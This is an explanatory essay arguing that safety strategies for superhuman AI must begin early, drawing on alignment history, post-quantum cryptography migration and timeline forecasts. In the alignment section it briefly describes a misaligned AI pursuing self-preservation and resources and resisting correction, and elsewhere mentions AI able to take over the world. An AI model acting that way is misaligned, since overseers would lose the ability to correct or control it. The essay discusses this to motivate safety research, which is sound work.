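# Preparing for superhuman AI: its strategic consequences and the case for safety strategies made in advance

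## What superhuman AI is, and how the question of preparing for it arose

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is general-purpose artificial intelligence that outperforms the best people, or large organisations of people, at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but a growing number of efforts openly aim to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists among them the start-up Safe Superintelligence and two established companies, Meta and Alibaba. The idea that humanity ought to prepare for such machines before they exist is almost as old as the computer. The case for preparing early is that some of the measures that might make superhuman AI safe, such as a new branch of science or a treaty between rival states, could take decades to work, and the machines may arrive sooner.

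### Human-level and superhuman AI

Human-level AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means AI about as capable as a skilled person across most cognitive tasks, though the boundary is vague and people draw it differently. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets it at the level of the median person. The paper sets a far higher bar for superhuman AI, which it abbreviates as ASI. The system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that size is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme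 case the experts could always keep up by building a superhuman AI and giving it the problem.

Other definitions are less demanding, or more so. Amadori and colleagues report that experts use "superintelligence" both for AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds in every domain and for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Two people who forecast superintelligence may therefore mean quite different things. For software, however, the gap between outperforming one expert and outperforming an organisation is probably smaller than it sounds, because anyone with enough computers can copy a program, including its memory. A single superhuman AI in Genewein and colleagues' sense might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

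Genewein and colleagues draw only approximate lines for human-level and superhuman AI. They use a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which defines an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but they use it to show that intelligence, defined this way, is a continuum, and that human-level and superhuman AI need only be far apart on it.

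Terms as loose as "human-level" and "superhuman" AI can still be useful for planning, the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He compares them to stages of a hike up a mountain that rises through a layer of cloud. The hikers can't identify the moment they enter or leave the cloud, but it is still sensible to bring a rope for the stretch with poor visibility and a camera for the view from above. Human-level AI corresponds to the cloud, and superhuman AI to the open air above it. The terms are most useful for planning ahead and least useful at the blurred edges. AI is now at or near the first edge of human level. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current systems already qualify, while Ord would set the bar somewhat higher but finds it "already getting a bit misty". For planning, he prefers to ask when AI will change civilisation dramatically,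 for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress or by leaving half of all people permanently unemployable.

Superhuman AI is general, unlike the many machines that already beat people at something. Chess is the standard example. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines played only a fair amateur game of chess, although at checkers they could outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Chess programs now defeat every human player, but they can do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from superhuman AI for the same reason.

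Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, uses this point to object to the whole idea, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters, and that it would not have to do so to be smarter than them. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but "smarter than a chimpanzee" still has a meaning, and chimpanzees' survival now depends on human forbearance. Russell seems right, though Kelly's premise remains a good reason not to treat a high score in one field as a sign of equal skill in another.

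Superhuman AI would not be all-powerful. Physical law and the mathematical difficulty of some problems would limit it as they limit everyone, and Genewein and colleagues caution that it might fail to cure ageing or restore the climate.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest publicly available AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programmers used AI to move Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues, who report this example, also describe AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the repairs. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. These laboratories also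 have stronger models than they have released.

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. It has proved that the equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It has also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Researchers did not expect this so soon. In a survey that the blogger Scott Alexander discussed on Slate Star Codex in 2017, AI specialists estimated, on average, that machines were nearly fifty years from doing original high-level mathematical research and eighty years from automating AI research, the specialists' own job.

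Systems that do mathematics at this level are not superhuman AI on any of the definitions above, although, unlike chess programs, they can often write software and prose as well. A proof-checking program can check a machine's proof at once, but much of what a large organisation does, such as deciding which product to build or whom to trust, has no such test. Genewein and colleagues describe current systems as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. They expect the unevenness to last, so that the first human-level AI will already be superhuman at many tasks.

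### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a machine would not come to do what people want just by being intelligent enough. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver does not make it refuse addresses that are divisible by 17; it gets to the chosen address more skilfully. Bostrom added that very different final goals tend to require the same intermediate ones. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among them. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and would be better able to do so than a less capable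 one.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagrees, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it, yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell answers that the machine may understand the trouble perfectly well, but that this won't change its behavior if its goals don't include avoiding it. His reply shows that a machine can understand a harm without having the goal of avoiding it, but not how often this will happen. The orthogonality thesis is likewise a claim about what is possible in principle, and learning what a given training method tends to produce requires experiments. The case for preparation needs only the weaker point that alignment is separate work, and that progress in capability does not guarantee that anyone has done it.

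### From Turing to the argument of 2015

Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio talk that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but found little comfort in the idea.

By the end of that decade, two other mathematicians had identified most of the problem. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that a good enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" and end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is essentially what is now called alignment. Wiener reached a similar conclusion from the speed of machines, without assuming they would ever be cleverer than people. In Wiener's example, the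 owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and may be bankrupt, with a warehouse of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its owners need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

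Good returned to the subject in 1965, in the passage that later writers quote most and that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper give in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Other remarks in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good show that he thought such a machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early.

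None of these passages contains an estimate of how long it would take to solve the problem of control, and for decades hardly anyone asked. According to Brundage, serious writing on long-term risks from AI appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and works of journalism until Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book argued against what Bostrom called the null hypothesis, the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. It gave human-level AI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but allowed for much later dates.

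In early 2015 the question entered the mainstream of the field. In an open letter published on 11 January, the Future of Life Institute (2015) argued that rapid progress had made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The Cambridge research centre CSER, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories, including Russell, all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the field's main scholarly association. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research.

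The argument about lead time, the time between starting a safety measure and its working in practice, took its familiar form in this period. Brundage complained that newspaper critics kept pointing to the limitations of current AI and missed the point that the challenge was large enough to warrant serious research even if decades remained. Alexander set out the reasoning in steps in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. Human-level AI will come eventually if civilisation survives, far more capable AI will follow, and in time human existence will depend on its goals. Alexander was over 95% confident of each of these steps, but only about 50% confident of the remaining ones, that useful research was already possible and that it would be unwise to wait until the need was plain. The median date for human-level AI in a survey of researchers was 2040, and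 Alexander thought 25 years was "not a lot of time" for problems of this kind, some of which philosophers had failed to settle in three centuries.

Commenters on Alexander's blog mostly accepted the first steps but balked at the last ones. They suggested that if Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up the punch cards. AI researchers in general reacted similarly. Of the 352 who answered the survey that Alexander discussed in 2017, 70% agreed that Russell's argument about badly chosen goals raised a problem that was at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger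 arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to strike the Earth in 2069, he argued, they would not wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

Both sides assumed there was a good deal of time. A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. In *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short" timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to begin preparing at once, since preparations "could take years or decades". Their opponents saw no evidence that such AI would come within 30 years, and preferred to work on the harms of existing systems. Ord notes that many firm believers in long timelines now say 10 or 20 years. In 2015 Brundage quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among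 the sceptics, for suggesting that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity. Amadori and colleagues quote a later estimate by Bengio of 5 to 20 years to superhuman intelligence.

Not everyone has shortened their timelines. One reader of Toner's essay described a room of leading computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". But people who follow AI closely have shortened theirs a lot, which changes what the 2015 argument implies. A safety measure that takes twenty years would have been ready in 2035 if work had begun in 2015, but if work begins now it will be ready in 2046, at the far end of what those people now call a long timeline.

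## The argument for preparing in advance

Alexander's steps and Russell's asteroid are parts of one argument. With its premises numbered, it goes like this:

1. Superhuman AI may become feasible within the period that governments, companies and researchers can sensibly plan for, say the next few decades.
2. Its effects would be very large and hard to reverse.
3. Some of the safety strategies that people may need have lead times of many years.
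4. Nobody could complete these strategies after superhuman AI had arrived.
5. So people must start on them before anyone knows when it will arrive.

The claim about feasibility requires only a chance of superhuman AI large enough to plan around, not a forecast that it will probably come by some date. Homeowners likewise insure against fires that will probably never happen. Somebody who put the chance at one in ten over twenty years could accept the claim, though somebody who thought such machines impossible could not.

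The claim about effects depends more on their being irreversible than on their being large. Societies have coped with many large changes by making mistakes and then correcting them. Cars, for example, killed people for decades before seat belts became normal. If people could correct their first mistakes with superhuman AI in the same way, it would be reasonable to wait and see what went wrong.

The claim about lead times is true if there is even one strategy that may be necessary and that more money can speed up only so much. If every necessary measure took six months, nobody would need to begin before the last year. The claim depends on how long the strategies will take, which may differ from how long similar work took in the past. It would fail if AI itself could do decades of safety work in a few months.

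Some AI safety strategies may be hard to complete after superhuman AI is built, for political reasons. States could still sign a treaty after one of them had built it, but that state might no longer see any reason to sign. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* describes a similar problem in computer security. Security teams can remove malware and patch bugs when they find them, but the cryptography underneath a system takes years to replace. If it fails with no replacement ready, there is no quick fix.

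The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the four premises alone. The argument also assumes that starting early does no harm of its own, and that any clear signs of superhuman AI will come too late to carry out the slowest strategies. If the signs came early enough, people could wait for them before starting.

### The timing condition

A strategy's lead time has two parts: the years it takes to develop (*d*) and the years it takes to put the result into use (*u*). If superhuman AI is *T* years away, preparation that starts today is late when

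*d* + *u* > *T*.

Suppose engineers need ten years to invent a way to check that no country is secretly training a forbidden AI system, and it takes another five to negotiate a treaty that relies on it and install the equipment. If superhuman AI arrives in twelve years, the treaty will be in place three years too late.

Nobody knows *T*, so people can only assign probabilities to its possible values. But if they wait for an unmistakable sign, and it comes *W* years before the arrival, they will be late whenever *d* + *u* exceeds *W*, however large *T* was. If the strategy takes fifteen years and the arrival is fifty years away, a sign in year forty-eight leaves only two years to prepare.

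The condition has a less welcome consequence as well. Starting a strategy now, instead of *k* years from now, decides whether it is ready in time only if

*d* + *u* ≤ *T* < *d* + *u* + *k*.

For a strategy that takes fifteen years, waiting five years matters only if superhuman AI arrives between fifteen and twenty years from now. If it arrives sooner, the strategy would be late even if it started today, and after twenty years there would be enough time despite the wait. A shorter timeline therefore weakens the case for starting any strategy that can no longer finish in time, unless a half-finished version would be useful or somebody can delay the arrival of superhuman AI.

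### Mosca's inequality and post-quantum cryptography

The model for this condition comes from computer security. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that a software update is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one.

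Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, asked whether the world would replace the old methods in time. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the old cryptography, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

some secrets will come out too soon. The *x* is there because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. President Trump cited this danger in an executive order that the Federal Register (2026) printed in June.

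The AI version replaces Mosca's *x* with development time. It drops *x* because superhuman AI has no obvious counterpart to the recorded message. It adds development time because nobody yet has a solution to alignment that would hold for superhuman systems, whereas cryptographers in 2015 already had what Mosca called "viable options" for a replacement.

Even a well-understood change can be slow. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a public competition for new algorithms in 2016. The first three standards came out in August 2024, according to Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a draft timetable under which NIST would discourage the old algorithms after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Regenscheid (2026), a co-author, repeated those dates this March.

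Trump's order brought part of this forward. It requires federal agencies to switch their most important systems to the new method of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030, and to the new digital signatures by the end of 2031. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, gives them until 2035 for everything else. The plan covers 19 years from the opening of the competition to the switch of the last federal system, with about eight years to develop the standards and eleven to put them into use.

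Vought thinks a quantum computer able to break the old methods may appear in the coming decade, so we can set *z* to 10. For a diplomatic file that must stay secret for ten years, *x* is also 10. If the file is on one of the most important systems, *y* is about 4 and the sum is about 14. If it is on a system that switches only in 2035, *y* is 9 and the sum is 19. Both sums are more than 10, so the move is already late for such files. If a file on one of the most important systems needs only five years of secrecy, the sum is about 9 and the move is in time by about a year.

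Then the danger moved closer, without any news about quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, three US security bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move immediately. The NSA didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened a particular algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used, probably offer much less security than people thought, or none. A day later, NIST (2026) urged all organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

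Planners had prepared for quantum computers, but the alarm came from AI. Fortunately, the same remedy works against both, and planners had it because NIST began in 2016. If NIST had waited for this month's warning, the same eight years of work would have produced standards at the end of 2034. The case is a strong illustration of the argument for preparing in advance, because the early start helped against a threat other than the one that prompted it.

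In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the three new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, although the attack has no practical use. NIST remains confident in its standards. Vought had already told agencies to build systems in which they can swap one algorithm for another, and had listed the third standard, which doesn't use lattices, as a fallback. Anyone preparing decades ahead would likewise do well to spend part of the effort on being able to change the plan.

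### Where the analogy fails

Cryptographers know what they are preparing for. Vought's memo lists the algorithms that a quantum computer would break, so an agency can search its systems for each one. Cryptographers can also test a replacement before the threat exists by trying to break it. Valsorda takes some comfort from Anthropic's attack because it shows that the AI companies are testing the new standards and that this was the best attack they found.

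Researchers disagree about which failures to expect from superhuman AI, and they have no superhuman system on which to test a remedy. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), preparing for AI is unusual because it typically requires complex predictions about new kinds of threat over decades, and because the people doing it often get little feedback on whether they are on the right track.

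The main unknown in the quantum inequality is *z*, and officials can at least set a schedule for *y*. In the AI inequality, *d* may be as uncertain as *T*, and for some research it may have no upper limit. Researchers could also wrongly believe they had solved alignment and put the result into use on time, whereas an agency that has replaced every algorithm in the table has done what it set out to do.

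### Whether the worry is premature

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is the best-known objection to starting early. It would be foolish to work on overpopulation there now, because nobody lives on Mars and the problem is very far off. Crowding would build up gradually over generations, in full view, and remedies such as more housing or fewer births would take no longer than the crowding itself. The Mars case therefore fails nearly every premise of the argument for preparing in advance. To use the comparison against preparing for AI, a critic has to show that AI would also bring long warning, short lead times or gradual harm, since Russell's asteroid example shows that distance in time alone is not enough.

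The asteroid comparison, however, makes the case for early preparation look too easy, because astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will hit and know roughly how to deflect it. The readers of Alexander's blog who imagined Turing locking up punch cards had a better objection than Ng's. On their view, work that starts too early may be useless because nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. If they are right, *d* in the inequality doesn't begin to shrink until some missing piece of knowledge is found.

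That limit is real, but it applies to some strategies much more than others. A method for correcting one AI design may be worthless if the design changes, while a way for rival states to inspect each other's computers depends less on what the computers are running. Early work can also supply the missing knowledge. Cryptographers held a conference on post-quantum methods in 2006, when a useful quantum computer was still very distant, and when NIST asked for candidates ten years later, the field had some to offer. The punch-card objection is also weaker now that researchers have capable agents to experiment on than it was in 2015, when they had to guess what advanced AI would be like.

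Another objection is that other problems deserve the money more. That objection affects how much early work to do, and a small field can be the right size for a distant danger, but it doesn't show that no early work should be done.

### Whether safety work could raise the damage

Safety work on AI may bring more powerful AI closer, because companies can sell and extend a system that behaves reliably. Replacing old cryptography doesn't have this effect on quantum computers. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures are dangerous because they can speed up AI development in this way.

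They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. A bystander should refuse, because a fall now will break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her.

The version about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures raise how powerful AI is expected to be at that point. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that they shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues regard this conclusion as highly implausible but find the argument surprisingly hard to answer. They don't extend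 it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

Optimists reply that failure isn't certain, because safety methods will keep improving. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making failures rarer only postpones the first one, which makes it worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and near-perfect safety requires far finer control than destruction does. Even if AI strengthens safety and destruction equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single swing toward destruction could be disastrous.

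Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a late one does 100, and safety work prevents the late failure with probability *q*. The expected damage with safety work is then 100(1 − *q*), which is lower than 1 only if *q* is above 99%. So the argument can hold even if late failure is not certain, provided that late failures are far worse than early ones.

The mitigation reply accepts that failure will happen and tries to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues object that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. Mitigation may also spread out the possible times of failure, and the added harm from later failures would then outweigh the harm avoided by earlier ones. They concede that measures that both make failure less likely and reduce its harm could be a good idea. They compare these to handles fixed to a rock face, which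 help a climber avoid falling and give her something to grab if she does.

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "holists" for people who object to judging a policy by its first failure. Some holists think that people would learn from a serious accident, and others that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues call the first view naive in its strongest form and the second a gamble. In the most interesting version of the objection, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack then becomes fifteen times bigger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure that the later AI disasters will happen regardless. A small early disaster might even prevent a larger one, and AI that seems safe might attract money that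 brings the final disaster forward.

The village example nonetheless shows the argument's weakest point, which is that it works only if the early fall ends the climb. An accident at one AI company would not obviously stop the others. If development carried on, refusing to do safety work would lead to the small disaster and then the large one, a total of 101 units of damage in the arithmetic above. A small disaster might frighten governments into stopping development, but that is a guess about politics that the rock climber analogy doesn't support. Cappelen and colleagues also allow, in a footnote, that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. Once the first failure could kill everyone, delaying it through safety work can't make it worse.

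The argument by Cappelen and colleagues does give a reason to be selective about safety strategies. It applies to work that makes today's systems just dependable enough for companies to build stronger ones, but not to an agreement to stop at a certain level of capability. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that their argument might support. Governments would need years to negotiate and enforce such measures, so anyone the argument persuades still has a reason to start early.

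## How much time may remain

The timing condition depends on *T*, the number of years until superhuman AI arrives. The many published forecasts of when it will arrive, or when some related milestone will be reached, range from next year to the next century. Planners can still use these forecasts if they treat a timeline as probabilities spread over many dates.

### Why a timeline should not be a single date

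Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Ord's essay for Forethought, published in March 2026, describes Kokotajlo's forecast at that time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

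The forecast is lopsided because AI can't arrive earlier than today but could be delayed for a very long time, so no single number describes it. Ord points out that almost anyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five. He suggests saying instead that it could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of arrival was 28% in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had about a two in three chance of being wrong.

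Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is broader still, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years and a median of 2038. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord gives two reasons for being so unsure. The first is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others see less clearly. The second is that many of these people are unsure themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

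### What forecasters expect, and of what

Some of the latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (amateur forecasters with outstanding records) surveyed in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

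The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying through gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the overall median falls in the late 2050s. (Multiplying two medians is rough, but it is good enough for planning.)

Barnett (2020) asked a similar question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on Metaculus, a forecasting website. To qualify, a system must, among other things, reliably get through a two-hour conversation with human judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. About 1,800 people have submitted forecasts. Their combined estimate was 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. The range is wide here too. In late 2025, the middle half of the forecast for a related question by Anthony (2020) ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

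The leaders of AI companies expect it sooner. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has recently shortened its timelines sharply. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group's forecasters, gave only a 28% chance of reaching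 that milestone by the end of the presidential term in January 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive model. This is a big change to base largely on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes, although simpler extrapolations gave them dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

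*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who expects a slowdown would therefore expect later dates than the group gives. The group itself calls for a pause, and if governments and companies agreed to one, its forecast dates would be too early.

### A strategy's chance of finishing in time

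If a safety strategy has a lead time of *L* years and work starts now, the chance that it finishes in time is

P(in time) = 1 − P(AI arrives within *L* years).

Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let it have some influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

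The same calculation works for a treaty or a research programme. The table measures time from March 2026 and uses the forecasts Ord and Kokotajlo held then.

| Lead time | Chance of finishing in time, Ord | Chance of finishing in time, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | about 45% |
| 12 years | 50% | about 22% |
| 25 years | about 36% | 10% |

Three of the figures are interpolated. Ord gives a 50% chance of arrival within 12 years and 90% within 100, but no figure for 25 years. From 12 years to 100 is about three doublings, and if each doubling adds the same amount of probability, the chance of arrival within 25 years is about 64%. Kokotajlo's figures for 5 and 12 years come from his median and the probabilities he gives for arrival during each presidential term.

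A strategy can be worth choosing even if it has a low chance of finishing in time. A 12-year strategy, which has a 50% chance on Ord's figures, is still the better choice if its success would be worth more than twice as much as the best thing people could finish right away. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a 25-year strategy would have to be worth ten times as much. Ord guesses that a person whose best project takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

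Shortening a strategy's lead time can greatly improve its chance of being ready in time. Cutting the lead time from 12 years to 5 raises that chance by 30 percentage points on Ord's forecast and by about 23 on Kokotajlo's. If people put off a five-year strategy for seven years, it won't be ready until year 12, and its chance on Ord's forecast falls from 80% to 50%.

Under the November forecast, a strategy that takes until the end of 2027 has only a 35–65% chance of being finished before AI overtakes the top experts, unless somebody slows development. The expert panel's forecast gives much better odds, about 80% for a strategy ready by 2039 and 60% for one ready by 2050. Even a one-in-five chance of being late is high if the strategy is necessary and nobody can complete it afterwards.

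These chances concern different deadlines. The panel's AGI might do an employee's work very well without being able to take over, so a safety strategy could still succeed some time after it appeared. The extra time depends on how quickly human-level AI becomes superhuman. Ord chose his milestone partly because he thinks people's plans need to have succeeded by then.

### Planning without a date

One mistake Ord warns officials against is picking whichever date is convenient because experts find it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, since the experts also find that credible. Because the outcome is uncertain, the town must prepare for an eruption next year as well as for a quiet decade.

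The other mistake is to wait until the date is clear. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events begin, when only the bluntest responses are left. The November update supports this view. Forecasters who study the question full time sharply changed their views within three months, and if they are now right, the warning came about a year before the events. That is enough time to pass an emergency law, but probably not to found a field of research or negotiate and enforce a complicated treaty.

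Ord advises hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI comes soon. Betting on early arrival would mean planning as though it were certain and dropping everything that takes longer. Suppose a ministry accepts Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years. If it spends a third of its safety budget on measures that would be ready by then, it is hedging. If it spends the whole budget on them and AI arrives in 2040, it will have wasted fourteen years in which it could have developed better measures that take longer.

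Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He suspects that people who work professionally on AI risk may err the other way, by betting on early dates, though he admits that it is hard to know everything they are working on. Whether this criticism is fair depends on whose forecast is right. Somebody who believes the November figures could put half of all effort into the next thirteen months just by following the probabilities. Another argument for leaning towards early dates is practical. It is easier to design a measure for next year, when the main companies and governments will be much the same as now, than for 2040.

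Strategies that take many years to prepare have to allow for changes in the world. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the next American presidential term will be over, and today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt. Ord suggests that US export controls on chips may also have backfired by then, by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. An inspection scheme that relies on American control of the chip supply could then be useless even if it were finished on time. Someone planning that far ahead would do better with a scheme that works whichever country or company is leading.

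### How far to trust the forecasts

Laboratory leaders have a financial interest in predicting short timelines, because their companies can raise money more easily if investors think the product is close. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that something like a country of geniuses in a data centre might exist by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that, despite their financial incentive, the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. If Hassabis's estimate of two to three years were too short by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. This range is only an illustration, because accuracy about the next product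 is weak evidence of accuracy about AGI.

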